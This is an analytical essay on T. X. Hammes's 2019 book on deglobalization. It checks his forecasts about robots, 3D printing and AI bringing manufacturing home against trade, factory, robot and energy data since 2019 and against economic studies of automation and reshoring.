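# T. X. Hammes's "Deglobalization and International Security": automation, manufacturing and the forecasts since 2019

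## The economic argument and the evidence Hammes gave for it

In *Deglobalization and International Security*, which Cambria Press published on 15 October 2019, T. X. Hammes examines how robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and 3D printing will affect world trade, and how a decline in trade will affect American defence policy. Hammes retired as a colonel after thirty years in the US Marine Corps and became a research fellow at the National Defense University in Washington. He expects factories to move back to the countries where their customers live, trade to shrink as a result, and American voters to lose interest in paying for order abroad. Most writers on the subject have instead expected new technology to bind countries more closely.

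Hammes had worked out the economic half of his argument in shorter pieces. *3-D Printing Will Disrupt the World in Ways We Can Barely Imagine* (2015) covered only that technology. *Will Technological Convergence Reverse Globalization?* (2016), published by the university's press in July, added robots, energy and farming. A few weeks later the online magazine War on the Rocks ran a condensed version, *The End of Globalization?* (2016). Hammes updated the figures in *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), a chapter for a volume from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford.

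In these papers, Hammes defined globalization as the worldwide integration of the movement of goods, capital and jobs, a definition he borrowed from *The Economist*. Deglobalization is a sustained fall in the movement of goods, services, capital and jobs between countries, relative to the size of the world economy. It is usually measured by the trade-to-GDP ratio, the value of exports plus imports divided by the value of everything an economy produces. Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, uses "fourth industrial revolution" to mean the simultaneous arrival of AI, robotics, 3D printing, new materials, biotechnology and new energy sources. Hammes uses "convergence" to mean that these technologies have a larger effect together than each would have alone. Mark Peters's review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* gives the example of a company that no longer needs plants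 scattered around the world because its robots, running on cheap clean power, operate 3D printers loaded with new materials. Hammes adds that the same technologies will produce "small, smart and cheap" weapons, meaning inexpensive guided drones, missiles and mines in large numbers.

### How, what and where

Hammes says companies spent about six decades moving production to poor countries because wages there were low, freight had become efficient and trade agreements made the move possible. He argues that if the wage gap closes, companies lose much of their reason to keep factories far away. He reaches this conclusion by asking how companies make things, then what they make, then where they make them.

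Hammes reported in 2016 that a robot doing routine electronics assembly cost about $4 an hour, and that Chinese labour costs had quadrupled in a decade to reach the same figure. He concluded that robots had already become cheaper than Chinese workers. He expected better sensors and AI to let robots take on more tasks, and "cobots", robots that work beside people, to bring automation to small firms at an average price of $24,000. (Statisticians track the spread of robots by robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers.) However, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy whose research Hammes relied on heavily, wrote in 2015 that manual labour still cost less than owning, running and maintaining a robot, given what robots could do, though it expected this to change soon.

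3D printing, or additive manufacturing, is the other half of the "how". Véronneau, Torrington and Hlávka, in *3D Printing*, describe a machine that builds an object in thin layers of metal or plastic from a digital description, whereas conventional machining cuts material away from a block. Printing had been slow, so firms had kept it for prototypes and very expensive parts. Hammes thought that was ending because, in April 2016, the company Carbon had started selling a printer that it described as a hundred times faster than earlier ones, and the parcel firm UPS was hosting a plant with a hundred printers and one employee per shift.

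A 3D printer can build shapes that no conventional tool can cut, so an engineer can design a part for its purpose without worrying about how to machine it. Boeing redesigned a cooling duct for the F/A-18 fighter as one printed piece instead of sixteen welded ones, and General Electric did the same with a jet-engine fuel nozzle that had consisted of eighteen parts. A printer also allows mass customization, making each item to a different specification at little or no extra cost, because only the software changes. Hammes claimed that only local facilities could meet the demand for customized goods. That conclusion seems hasty, because a printer in Shenzhen can make a thousand different shoe soles as easily as a printer in Ohio. Ohio's advantage is delivery time, which matters a great deal for some products but hardly at all for others.

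Under the old system, as Hammes describes it, one country receives raw materials and makes sub-assemblies, a second assembles and packs the product, and a third buys it. Under the new one, smaller quantities of raw material travel to a point near the customer, where a robot or printer makes the product. An earlier Atlantic Council report, *Could 3D Printing Change the World?* (2011), had described the same idea, with design files crossing borders instead of products. Hammes believed that reshoring, the return of production to the country where the product is sold, had started. American manufacturing had lost eight million jobs between 1998 and 2009 and regained about one million in the next six years. In a BCG survey of US manufacturing executives, 31 percent said they would put new capacity for the American market in the United States and 20 percent said China. Two years earlier, 30 percent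 had chosen China and 20 percent the United States. The survey recorded intentions, however, and a partial recovery of jobs after a deep recession would have been likely with or without robots.

The argument holds only if materials and components are not much cheaper abroad, as an invented example shows. If a part takes two hours of work, labour costs $4 an hour abroad and $20 an hour at home, and shipping costs $5, the foreign part costs $13 and the home-made part $40, a difference of $27. If robots then do the work for $4 an hour in both places, the home-made part costs $8, which is $5 less than the foreign one. But if materials and components are $6 cheaper abroad, the foreign part comes to $7, and production stays abroad.

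In symbols, foreign production pays as long as

h × (w₁ − w₂) + (m₁ − m₂) > s

where h is the hours of work, w₁ and w₂ the hourly cost of that work at home and abroad, m₁ and m₂ the cost of everything else that goes into the part, and s the cost of shipping. Robots push the first term to zero and do nothing to the second. So the argument needs an assumption that Hammes's wage figures cannot supply: that once labour drops out, the remaining costs are no lower abroad, or lower by less than the freight.

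Hammes offered reasons to think the other costs favour the United States. Energy was cheaper there, local production kept designs away from Chinese counterfeiters, firms could hold less stock, and designers could work next to the production line. But neither the 2016 paper nor the 2018 chapter compares the price of components or the number of nearby suppliers, where one would expect China to have an advantage after decades of manufacturing for the world. The book partly addresses this, since according to Peters it compares countries using Michael Porter's "diamond" model, in which supporting industries are one of the four elements. Hammes also reported that Chinese manufacturers were buying robots to stay competitive, and cheap robots help a factory in Guangdong as much as one in Michigan.

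### Services, energy and food

Hammes applied the same reasoning to office work. Companies had moved call centres to India and the Philippines for cheap labour, but if software answers the routine calls, native speakers at home can take the few hard ones. He pointed to an insurer, United Services Automobile Association, that had paired AI with human agents and reported lower costs and happier customers, and to "Jill Watson", a program that Georgia Tech used as a teaching assistant in an online course without the students noticing. In general, he expected machines to take routine tasks, including mental ones, and people to keep the rest. He conceded that robots that clean, deliver or stock shelves have little effect on trade, because they replace workers who were already local.

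Hammes also expected energy to become more local, for reasons that have little to do with wages. Coal and oil travel the world by ship, while electricity from wind and sun can cross a neighbouring border but not an ocean. Renewables made up 58.5 percent of net additions to the world's generating capacity in 2014. Hammes expected electric cars to extend the effect to transport. He cited Morgan Stanley's prediction that electric vehicles would outsell petrol ones in 2040, and the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie for a possible fall in American petrol demand from 9.3 to 6.5 million barrels a day by 2035. Shale gas fits the argument less well. Hammes counted fracking as a localizing force because it cut American imports, but a country with a gas surplus can export it, and companies liquefy gas mainly to ship it. In the middle of Hammes's discussion of energy, the Hoover volume prints a remark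 by Tsunehiko Yanagihara, who expected the United States to be able to produce some 95 million tonnes of liquefied gas in 2030 and regarded this as a basis for "global interdependence".

Hammes wrote at length about food in his 2016 papers. He described an indoor farm in Tokyo that grew 30,000 heads of lettuce a day on less than half a football field, and whose owners planned a second plant for 500,000. He thought such farms could undercut the trade in fresh vegetables, herbs and flowers, but was less sure about grain. If engineers could make vat-grown meat cheap and palatable, he wrote, it would reduce trade in both meat and the soybeans that feed livestock. By 2018 he mentioned farming only in passing, but he returned to it in the book. Sarah Tenney's review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Deglobalization and International Security*, lists vertical farms among the book's reasons for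 expecting less trade.

### The forecasts with dates

Several of Hammes's predictions carry a date, and most of them came from somebody else.

| Forecast | Date due | Source and year | Where Hammes used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sales reach 400,000 a year | 2018 | Nextbigfuture, a technology news site, 2016 | 2016 and 2018 |
| 52 percent of surveyed chief executives expect high-volume 3D printing within three to five years | 2019–2021 | PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, 2016 | 2016 and 2018 |
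| 25 percent of manufacturing automated, up from 10 percent | 2025 | BCG, 2015 | 2016 and 2018 |
| 38 percent of US jobs at risk from automation within fifteen years | About 2032 | PwC, 2017 | 2018 |
| US petrol demand could fall to 6.5 million barrels a day | 2035 | Wood Mackenzie, quoted in 2016 | 2016 |
| Electric vehicles outsell petrol vehicles | 2040 | Morgan Stanley, quoted in 2018 | 2018 |
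| Manufacturing, services and energy become local over "the next decade or two" | 2026–2038 | Hammes, 2016 and 2018 | His own |

Hammes's papers apply BCG's automation forecast to all manufacturing, giving a figure of 25 percent. BCG's *Takeoff in Robotics Will Power the Next Productivity Surge in Manufacturing* estimated that robots did around 10 percent of the manufacturing tasks that machines *can* do, and forecast that this share would rise to nearly 25 percent by 2025. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2015) reported the forecast the same way. If machines could do half of all manufacturing tasks, BCG's forecast would mean that robots would do about an eighth of all manufacturing, half the share in Hammes's papers.

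The printing figure counts the opinions of managers at more than a hundred firms, and PwC's 38 percent is an estimate of jobs that machines *could* take. Tenney reports the book's range as 38 to 42 percent over the next couple of decades, which Hammes drew from PwC and from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. In 2016 Hammes had used Frey and Osborne's better-known figure of 47 percent.

More important, none of the forecasts Hammes borrowed about robots, printers and jobs is about trade. All of them could come true with the robots in China. Hammes himself inferred that automation would lead to local production, and the only forecast of this in the table is his own.

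### The trade figures up to 2016

Hammes thought deglobalization had already begun, and he cited a seemingly striking fall in trade. According to the World Bank figures in his 2018 chapter, world trade in goods fell 13.2 percent, from $18.995 trillion in 2014 to $16.482 trillion in 2015, a year without a world recession. The United Nations trade body, UNCTAD (2016), noted that the value of trade had not fallen during an economic expansion since 2001.

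The dollar value of goods trade fell in 2015, but its volume rose. In *Trade growth to remain subdued in 2016* (2016), the World Trade Organization (WTO) estimated that volume, which is adjusted for prices and exchange rates, had grown by 2.8 percent. It later revised this to 2.7 percent in *General trends and drivers of world trade in 2015*. Since value was 0.868 of its 2014 level and volume was 1.027, average dollar prices were 0.845 of their 2014 level (0.868 / 1.027), a fall of about 15.5 percent. At 2014 prices, the goods traded in 2015 would have been worth some $19.5 trillion, half a trillion more than the year before. UNCTAD's lower estimate of volume growth, about 1.5 percent, implies a price fall of 14.5 percent. On either estimate, prices and exchange rates account for the whole drop that Hammes cited.

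Most of the fall in the dollar value of world trade in 2015 came from oil. Fuel prices fell by more than 40 percent that year, according to Dutch government statistics cited in Quartz's *Global trade contracted more in 2015* (2016), while a strong dollar reduced the dollar value of goods priced in other currencies. According to the WTO's *Merchandise trade and trade in commercial services* (2016), the value of exports fell 25 percent for fuels and mining products, 11 percent for farm products and 5 percent for manufactures. Robots and 3D printers affect manufactures, the category that fell least. Hammes blurred the distinction by writing of a decline in "manufacturing" when his figures covered all merchandise, including crude oil and iron ore. He also put world economic growth for the year at 0.3 percent, while the WTO put it at 2.4 percent in real terms.

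The trade-to-GDP ratio supports his argument only a little more. The long World Bank series on IndexMundi's *World* page shows the ratio rising from 25 percent in 1970 to a peak of 61 percent in 2008, so globalization had stopped advancing at its old pace. But the chart Hammes printed in 2016, from the data then available, puts world trade in goods and services at 59.2 percent of GDP in both 2008 and 2014. The big fall in that chart is China's, from 56.8 to 41.5 percent. The ratio is also sensitive to oil prices, because oil makes up a larger share of trade than of total output. When oil gets cheaper, the ratio drops even if the volume of trade stays the same.

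Trade growth had slowed. According to the WTO, trade volume had grown at roughly the same rate as the world economy since 2012, whereas it used to grow twice as fast. The year that best supports Hammes's case is 2016, when trade volume grew by 1.3 percent and world GDP by 2.3 percent (WTO 2017), so trade shrank relative to output even after adjusting for prices.

It is less clear that technology contributed to the slowdown in trade. The IMF's *Keeping the Wheels of Trade in Motion* (2016) attributed about three-quarters of the slowdown since 2012 to weak economic activity, especially weak investment. Trade costs, partly from protectionism, and changes in global supply chains explained almost half of the rest. That leaves about an eighth of the slowdown unexplained, though automation might also account for part of the supply-chain effect. The World Bank's *Emerging economies drive global trade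 volatility in 2015* (2016) points to China's shift from investment towards consumption, which cut its imports. Hammes himself wrote in 2016 that the world was only "on the cusp" of the shift to automation and that cobots made up less than 5 percent of robot sales, so these machines could hardly have been holding back trade since 2011.

His figures on finance are stronger evidence of deglobalization but weaker evidence for its cause. Cross-border financial flows collapsed in 2008 because of a banking crisis, then settled at less than half their earlier level. Foreign direct investment in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2016, to $391 billion, and Hammes noted that nearly 70 percent of the 2015 inflow went into manufacturing. Such investment includes purchases of existing companies, so it need not mean new factories. A foreign firm that does build a plant in Ohio instead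 of exporting there moves fewer goods across borders but more capital, and *The Economist*'s definition of globalization includes both.

### Data, and the claim about politics

Hammes addressed the objection, made in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2016, that globalization was speeding up because cross-border data flows had grown 45-fold in a decade. Analysts at the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, valued these flows at $2.8 trillion and thought they now contributed more to the economy than trade in goods. Hammes replied that $2.8 trillion was small compared with a world GDP of $74 trillion (it is just under 4 percent), that the analysts admitted it was hard to convert terabytes into dollars, and that 70 percent of peak internet traffic was streamed video and music. He could not see how entertainment made the world economy more integrated, and left the question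 for further research.

Hammes was right to distrust the traffic figures, but they give his own argument little support either. A film uses far more data than the design file for a turbine blade, so the share of traffic that is entertainment is a poor guide to the value of the rest. His theory also implies that some of the rest should be growing, because local printing replaces a shipped product with a transmitted design. If an American company sells a design that a German factory prints, goods trade falls while the two economies stay connected. *The Economist*'s formula of goods, capital and jobs leaves that sale out. The publisher's description of the 2019 book defines globalization more broadly, as the integration of trade, services, investments and *ideas*, which makes the objection stronger than it was in 2018.

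Hammes saw technology as only one cause of deglobalization. He counted more than 3,500 protectionist measures since 2008, cited polls in which American support for trade fell from 78 percent in 2002 to 53 percent in 2008, and expected China's internet censorship to cut the country off from part of the world economy. But in 2016 he wrote that the flattening of trade "could simply be a pause" and that planners should consider deglobalization as one possible future.

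Two years later Hammes had dropped most of his caution. He argued that even if politics swung back towards free trade, the new technologies would "still make it more profitable to produce in the target market". The synopsis of *Deglobalization* (2019), an edition of the book that Naval Institute Press had announced for May of that year, likewise claims that firms will earn more by producing and selling locally than internationally. This is the strongest form of his thesis, and it is harder to confirm. The evidence would have to be companies that bring production home while free to import, because robots or 3D printers have made it cheaper there, and not companies that return to escape a tariff.

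## Trade, factories, robots and energy since 2019

Hammes predicted that robots and 3D printers would make local production profitable. If they have, trade should have shrunk relative to output since 2019, and factories in rich countries should have produced more. Official statistics can be used to check for both changes, but not to determine why a particular company moved production.

### World trade

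According to World Bank figures, trade in goods and services equalled about 56 percent of world GDP in 2019, 52 percent in the pandemic year of 2020 and 63 percent in 2022, slightly above the 2008 peak. By 2024 it was back to about 57 percent. High oil and gas prices raised the 2022 figure, as low oil prices had reduced the 2015 figure. Apart from these swings, the ratio fell by a few percentage points between 2008 and 2024. This decline is too slight to count as deglobalization, but trade is no longer rising steeply relative to GDP as it did before 2008.

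The volume of goods trade grew by 4.6 percent in 2025, according to Onyango's report on the launch of the WTO's March 2026 forecast. The WTO had predicted 2.4 percent the previous October. Freight News' *World trade outlook slows amid Middle East conflict* reports that trade in commercial services grew by 5.3 percent. The WTO expected growth in goods trade to slow to 1.9 percent in 2026, partly because importers had rushed goods in during 2025 to beat new tariffs, and then to rise to 2.6 percent in 2027. It expected services trade to keep growing at about 5 percent a year, whereas Hammes had expected AI to bring service work home as well.

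AI hardware accounts for much of the surprise. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) attributes almost half of the growth in goods trade in 2025 to AI-related investment. Transport Topics (2026) lists the goods involved as electronics, semiconductors, generators, building materials and other equipment. So far, building the computers that run AI has increased trade, whereas Hammes expected AI to reduce it.

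Without AI-related investment, goods trade would have grown by roughly 2.4 percent in 2025, while the world economy grew by a little under 3 percent. This gap is weak evidence for Hammes's argument, because the calculation removes AI spending from trade but not from GDP, and companies would have spent some of that money on other imports. If the AI boom ends, the growth rates of 2025 would also be a poor guide to the next decade.

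Asian economies accounted for about 71 percent of the increase in trade volume in 2025, according to Transport Topics, while North America lagged in both exports and imports.

### American factories

American factories produced about as much in 2025 as in 2019, going by the Federal Reserve's index of manufacturing output. Manufacturing employment was slightly below its 2019 average of 12.8 million. The flat output is harder to reconcile with Hammes's forecast than the flat employment, which alone would not count against it because factories full of robots could return without bringing many jobs.

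Spending on factory construction in the United States rose from about $80 billion in 2019 to about $230 billion in 2024, according to the Census Bureau, and then began to fall. Inflation accounted for less than half of the increase. Much of the money went into semiconductor and battery plants after Congress passed two large subsidy laws in August 2022. A chip plant takes years to build and equip, so some of this construction may still add to output. But plants built because of subsidies are weak evidence that robots have made it cheap to manufacture in the United States.

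Counts of reshored jobs are mostly counts of announcements, so they look far more impressive than the employment figures, which measure whether manufacturing has actually grown. The Reshoring Initiative, a nonprofit that encourages companies to bring production back, counted about 244,000 jobs announced in 2024 by returning American companies and by foreign companies investing in the United States. Its counts for 2020 to 2024 add up to more than a million. Manufacturing employment ended those five years roughly where it started, and fell by around 100,000 in 2024. Both sets of figures can be right, because an announced job may arrive years later or never, and another factory may have closed by the time it does.

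The United States also did not become much less dependent on foreign goods. Goods imports were worth between 11 and 12 percent of American GDP in both 2019 and 2024. China's share of these imports fell from about 22 percent in 2017 to about 13 percent in 2024, while the shares of Mexico and Vietnam grew. Some of the goods from Mexico and Vietnam contain Chinese components, so the direct import figures overstate the fall in American dependence on China. Hammes had expected production to move from Asia to the United States, but much of it moved to other low-wage countries.

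### Where the robots went

The forecast that robot sales would reach 400,000 a year by 2018 came true, and sales have kept growing. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The number of robots in factories worldwide reached 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier.

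Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total and about nine times as many as American factories. The density figures in the table come from the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* and, for South Korea, from *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 |
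|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% | 62 |
| Canada | almost 4,000 | +5% | 241 |

Trends in robot installations differed among rich consumer markets. Installations fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany, and Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reports a fall of 11 percent for the European Union as a whole. American installations were the third highest on record, but Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) reports that the 34,200 robots installed in 2024 were only 30 percent more than ten years before.

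Hammes's main example of robots undercutting Chinese workers was electronics assembly. China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is two and a half times the number installed by all American industries. Hammes was therefore right that machines would replace cheap labour in electronics, but many of them did so in China, often in the same factories. Chinese companies supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China that year.

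CSIS suggests one reason is that a typical robot today performs a narrow range of tasks quickly and accurately, so a company needs large production volumes to justify buying it. This mostly favours big plants that serve many countries, which China already had. Hammes expected flexible machines to make small local plants competitive, and cheaper programming and better machine vision may yet do that.

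Robot density complicates the comparison. The International Federation of Robotics reported 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China for 2023 but 166 for 2024, while the US figure rose from 295 to 307. China's figure fell because the federation switched to updated employment data from China's statistics bureau. Metalworking News' *China overtakes Germany and Japan in robot density* reports that the older series used a manufacturing workforce of around 37 million. China had about 2 million robots in 2024, according to The Robot Report, so the new figure implies a workforce of about 120 million (2,000,000 ÷ 166 × 10,000).

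China has about five times as many robots as the United States, and the total is the better measure of where automated production takes place. American factories are well ahead in density, the number of robots per worker, which better measures how far machines have replaced people. Chinese manufacturing therefore still relies heavily on people, and robots can explain only part of its strength. But China's density rose by 17 percent in 2024, compared with 4 percent in North America, and at those rates China would pass the United States by about 2030.

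### Hammes's account at mid-decade

Hammes returned to manufacturing in a chapter of *Strategic Assessment 2025*, which the National Defense University published in February 2026. An uncorrected proof of the chapter gives 2022 robot densities of 392 for China and 285 for the United States. *A Time to Act* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the same American figure. The Chinese figure comes from the older series, and in the revised data the United States ranks above China.

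The proof also gives China 31.6 percent of world manufacturing output and the United States 15.9 percent, so China makes about twice as much. The foreword to Lynch's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2026) puts China's share at close to a third. SCSP's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), by an American nonprofit that studies technological competition, gives China nearly 35 percent and the United States around 12, which is nearly three times as much. SCSP's ratio is probably higher because it uses gross output, which counts a component again each time it becomes part of another product.

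Hammes concluded that the United States excels in innovative manufacturing and China in capital-intensive manufacturing, a considerable change from his earlier view. In 2018 he wrote that the new technologies would give the United States "significant advantages" over China and Russia if it managed them well. In *Contemporary Great Power Technological Competitive Factors in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Hammes and DiEuliis (2020) called the United States "particularly well positioned", provided it changed its immigration policy to attract talent. They thought China was also well positioned but had to overcome growing distrust of its government.

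Hammes had expected robots and printers, which are capital, to take away China's advantage. If China now excels in the manufacturing that depends most on machines, it has kept its position after losing much of its wage advantage. The condition "if managed well" allows Hammes to say that Washington managed the change badly. It also makes the 2018 forecast hard to refute, because almost any American disappointment could count as mismanagement.

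*Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade*, the National Defense University's summary of the volume, reports from Hammes's chapter that China is investing heavily in advanced manufacturing to prevent manufacturers from moving to countries with lower wages. This bears directly on his theory, because automation in this case keeps production where it is. The summary adds that the United States leads in AI, biotechnology and advanced computing and "can be competitive" in advanced manufacturing, and it calls for more people to train as industrial workers. SCSP was less hopeful, judging with high confidence that China leads in advanced manufacturing.

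Policy contributed a lot to this. SCSP reports that Chinese net lending to manufacturers rose from $63 billion in 2019 to more than $680 billion in the first three quarters of 2023. *Made in China 2025*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's study for Congress on Beijing's 2015 industrial plan, found that China broadly met its goals in only about half of the plan's sectors. The commission still concluded that the plan had strengthened China's position as the world's industrial hub. Hammes's cost comparison made little allowance for a government willing to spend on this scale.

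### Energy

In 2018 Hammes expected renewable energy to "steadily reduce the long-range shipment of coal, oil, and gas". Coal trade instead reached a record in 2024. Trade in liquefied natural gas grew from about 355 million tonnes in 2019 to about 410 million in 2024, and the United States became the largest exporter in 2023. American exports reached nearly 90 million tonnes in 2024, not far below the 95 million that Yanagihara, in the Hoover volume, had thought possible by 2030. Fracking cut American imports, as Hammes said, but it also led the United States to export gas to Europe and Asia.

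Hammes also expected oil to stay near or below $50 a barrel for a decade or more. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $64 in 2019, $42 in 2020, $71 in 2021 and $101 in 2022. It then averaged a little over $80 for two years and about $69 in 2025, before the war with Iran pushed up fuel costs in 2026. Only the 2020 price fits his forecast, and that was because of the pandemic. Adjusting for inflation makes the forecast look somewhat better, since $50 in 2018 was worth about $64 in 2025.

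Hammes's forecast about electric cars has held up better. Battery cars and plug-in hybrids made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024, so electric vehicles may outsell petrol ones before 2040, the date Morgan Stanley forecast. The effect on fuel demand has been slower. American petrol demand was still about 9 million barrels a day in 2024, well above the 6.5 million that Wood Mackenzie thought possible by 2035.

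Generating electricity locally has also created a new trade in equipment. China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its batteries. The National Defense University's summary of Hammes's own chapter lists solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles among the industries China now leads. A country that replaces imported oil with solar power and electric cars may therefore import less from the Gulf and more from China.

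Even so, replacing imported fuel with imported panels should reduce the value of trade in the long run, because a buyer imports a panel once and fuel every year. Suppose one kilowatt of panels costs $100 and generates 30,000 kilowatt-hours over 25 years. A power station that turns half the energy in its fuel into electricity would need about 205 million British thermal units of gas to generate as much. At $10 per million, that gas would cost about $2,000, twenty times as much as the panels. Batteries and other equipment would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Hammes's reasoning is sound on this point. The switch has not yet reduced fuel shipments, because world demand for energy has kept growing and renewables have met part of that growth without replacing much of the existing supply.

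### Tariffs, export controls and the pandemic

Trade policy also changed after 2018. The United States put tariffs on most Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019 and on goods from nearly every country in 2025. The WTO estimates that the share of world trade on most-favoured-nation terms, under which a country charges all WTO members the same tariff, has fallen to 72 percent. The tariffs did less damage in 2025 than the WTO had predicted because, Onyango reports, Washington suspended many of them until August and granted numerous exemptions, and few countries retaliated.

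Tariffs explain the shift in American imports better than robots do. A robot costs the same whether its owner competes with a factory in China or in Vietnam, but the American tariffs on Chinese goods apply only to China. If automation had been the main cause, imports from all low-wage countries should have fallen, but the decline was in imports from China.

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These controls reduce trade directly, and they give China a reason to make its own versions whatever the cost. Xinhua reports that China's robotics strategy under its 2026–2030 plan emphasises technological self-reliance. If China succeeds, some trade will disappear even though local production was never cheaper.

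The pandemic gave companies another reason to move production home. Goods trade fell by about 5 percent in 2020 and more than recovered in 2021, but shortages of chips, medical supplies and shipping space showed companies the risk of relying on distant suppliers. Companies that accept higher costs at home for a more reliable supply are reshoring for a different reason from the one Hammes gave.

The International Federation of Robotics, whose members sell robots, also attributes the recent increase in factory relocation to trade and industrial policy and to the need for more resilient supply chains. It expects new plants in high-wage countries to need more robots. Hammes argued the reverse, that cheap robots would cause the relocation. *Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade* likewise attributes economic fragmentation to great-power rivalry and the resulting trade barriers.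 That explanation comes from chapters other than Hammes's and does not use his theory.

In Brazil, the effects of automation are hard to separate from those of tariffs. Robot installations there rose by 38 percent in 2025, and the federation thinks investment by Chinese carmakers probably caused the increase. A Chinese company that builds cars with robots in Brazil for Brazilian buyers is doing what Hammes predicted. But Brazil has also been raising its tariff on imported electric cars, which may have left the company little choice but to build there.

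Tariffs and robots can also combine to bring production home, as the hypothetical part from the discussion of Hammes's economic argument shows. In the version with cheaper foreign materials, the part costs $7 from abroad, including shipping, and $8 from a robotic factory at home, so a tariff of just over $1 would bring production home. If people did the work at home for $20 an hour, the part would cost $40 there, and the tariff would have to exceed $33. The tariff triggers the move, but robots make a small tariff enough. National totals include the new factory but don't show why it was built, so separating the two causes requires comparing companies or industries that faced the same tariffs but automated to different degrees.

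## Studies and company cases on whether automation brings work home

Economists have compared industries, regions and firms that bought different numbers of robots, and their results conflict. Some studies find that robots draw production out of poorer countries, while others find that companies with robots buy more from those countries than before.

### Robots and the location of production

Krenz, Prettner and Strulik (2020), in *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers*, found the effect Hammes predicted. They used international tables of what each manufacturing industry buys at home and abroad, and treated a shift towards domestic suppliers as reshoring. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 3.5 percent more reshoring. Since something else could have caused both, they also estimated the effect using robot adoption in countries with a similar mix of industries,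 which lowered the figure to 2.5 percent. The World Economic Forum's *Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (2019) explains the theory behind the study. As robots become more productive, more firms find it cheapest to produce at home. This happens at any tariff level, but a tariff speeds it up.

The effect is small. American robot density rose by 12 robots per 10,000 workers between 2023 and 2024, which on this estimate would raise reshoring by about 3 percent. The increase is 3 percent of existing reshoring, which is far less than 3 percent of production.

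Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, studied whether American automation took work away from Mexico, where many factories assemble goods for American buyers. Faber compared local labour markets between 1990 and 2015, measuring how heavily each depended on export industries in which American factories were installing robots. Mexico had about 270,000 fewer jobs than it would have had without the American robots, and exports and the number of exporting plants fell on a similar scale. Machine operators with little schooling lost the most.

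*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) found a milder effect on Mexican exports from 2004 to 2014. One more American robot per 1,000 workers reduced growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent and had no effect on wage employment. Robot density rose by about half a robot per 1,000 workers over the decade, so the reduction was closer to 3 percent.

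Neither study of Mexico shows that production moved to the United States. Faber points out that the results would look the same if companies had only sent less new production to Mexico. Trade falls either way, as Hammes expected, but only a return of production would add to American output.

Across rich countries as a group, however, robots increased trade with poorer countries. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, followed trade and robot use by country and industry over two decades. To separate the effect of robots from other influences on trade, they predicted robot use from a country's wages, the share of an industry's tasks that robots can do and the world's stock of robots. A 10 percent rise in a rich country's robot density led to 6.1 percent more imports from poorer countries in the same industry and 11.8 percent more exports to them, and the rich country's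 trade balance improved. According to Faber, the increase in imports disappears when the analysis covers only the United States, which fits the Mexican findings.

Automation can raise imports because a company that cuts its costs sells more and needs more parts. Suppose a bicycle maker builds 1,000 bicycles a year with ten imported parts in each, 10,000 parts in all. It buys robots that make two of the ten parts at home, and its costs fall so far that it can lower its price and sell 1,500 bicycles. It now imports eight parts for each, or 12,000. In general, imports rise if

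(1 − d) × (1 + g) > 1

where d is the share of imported parts that the robots replace and g is the growth in sales. With d at 20 percent, imports rise if sales grow by more than 25 percent. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found that parts and components accounted for most of the extra imports, as this explanation implies.

The best evidence on individual companies comes from Spain, where Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, used an annual survey that covered 5,840 manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. In the 2014 survey, the third of firms that used robots accounted for 72 percent of exports. Firms that adopt robots are already larger and more productive, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Stapleton and Webb instead used the text of robot patents to identify tasks robots had become able to do, then looked at industries and regions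 where many people had done those tasks in 1981. Firms there had more reason to buy robots, regardless of their trade plans.

Robots caused Spanish firms to import more from lower-income countries and open more subsidiaries there. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The patent method implies a roughly thirteenfold rise in imports. That figure is hard to take literally, and it partly reflects firms that had imported nothing before. Comparing the same firms before and after they adopted robots gives a rise of about 50 percent.

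The effect of robots on imports depended on whether a firm was already importing from lower-income countries when it adopted them. Firms that were not became more likely to start, because setting up foreign supply has a fixed cost and the robots made them productive enough to afford it. Firms that already imported heavily from those countries are closer to the ones Hammes had in mind. After they adopted robots, the lower-income share of their imports fell by about 39 percentage points, but the value of those imports did not change detectably. Stapleton and Webb suggest that these firms started buying from other rich countries. However, the sample was small, and the estimate for import value is too imprecise to rule out a large fall.

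One Spanish result partly supports Hammes. After adopting robots, firms were more likely to report that their main foreign subsidiary made products similar to those they made in Spain, but no more likely to report that it assembled Spanish parts. This is consistent with companies moving production closer to foreign customers, though the same firms were also importing more.

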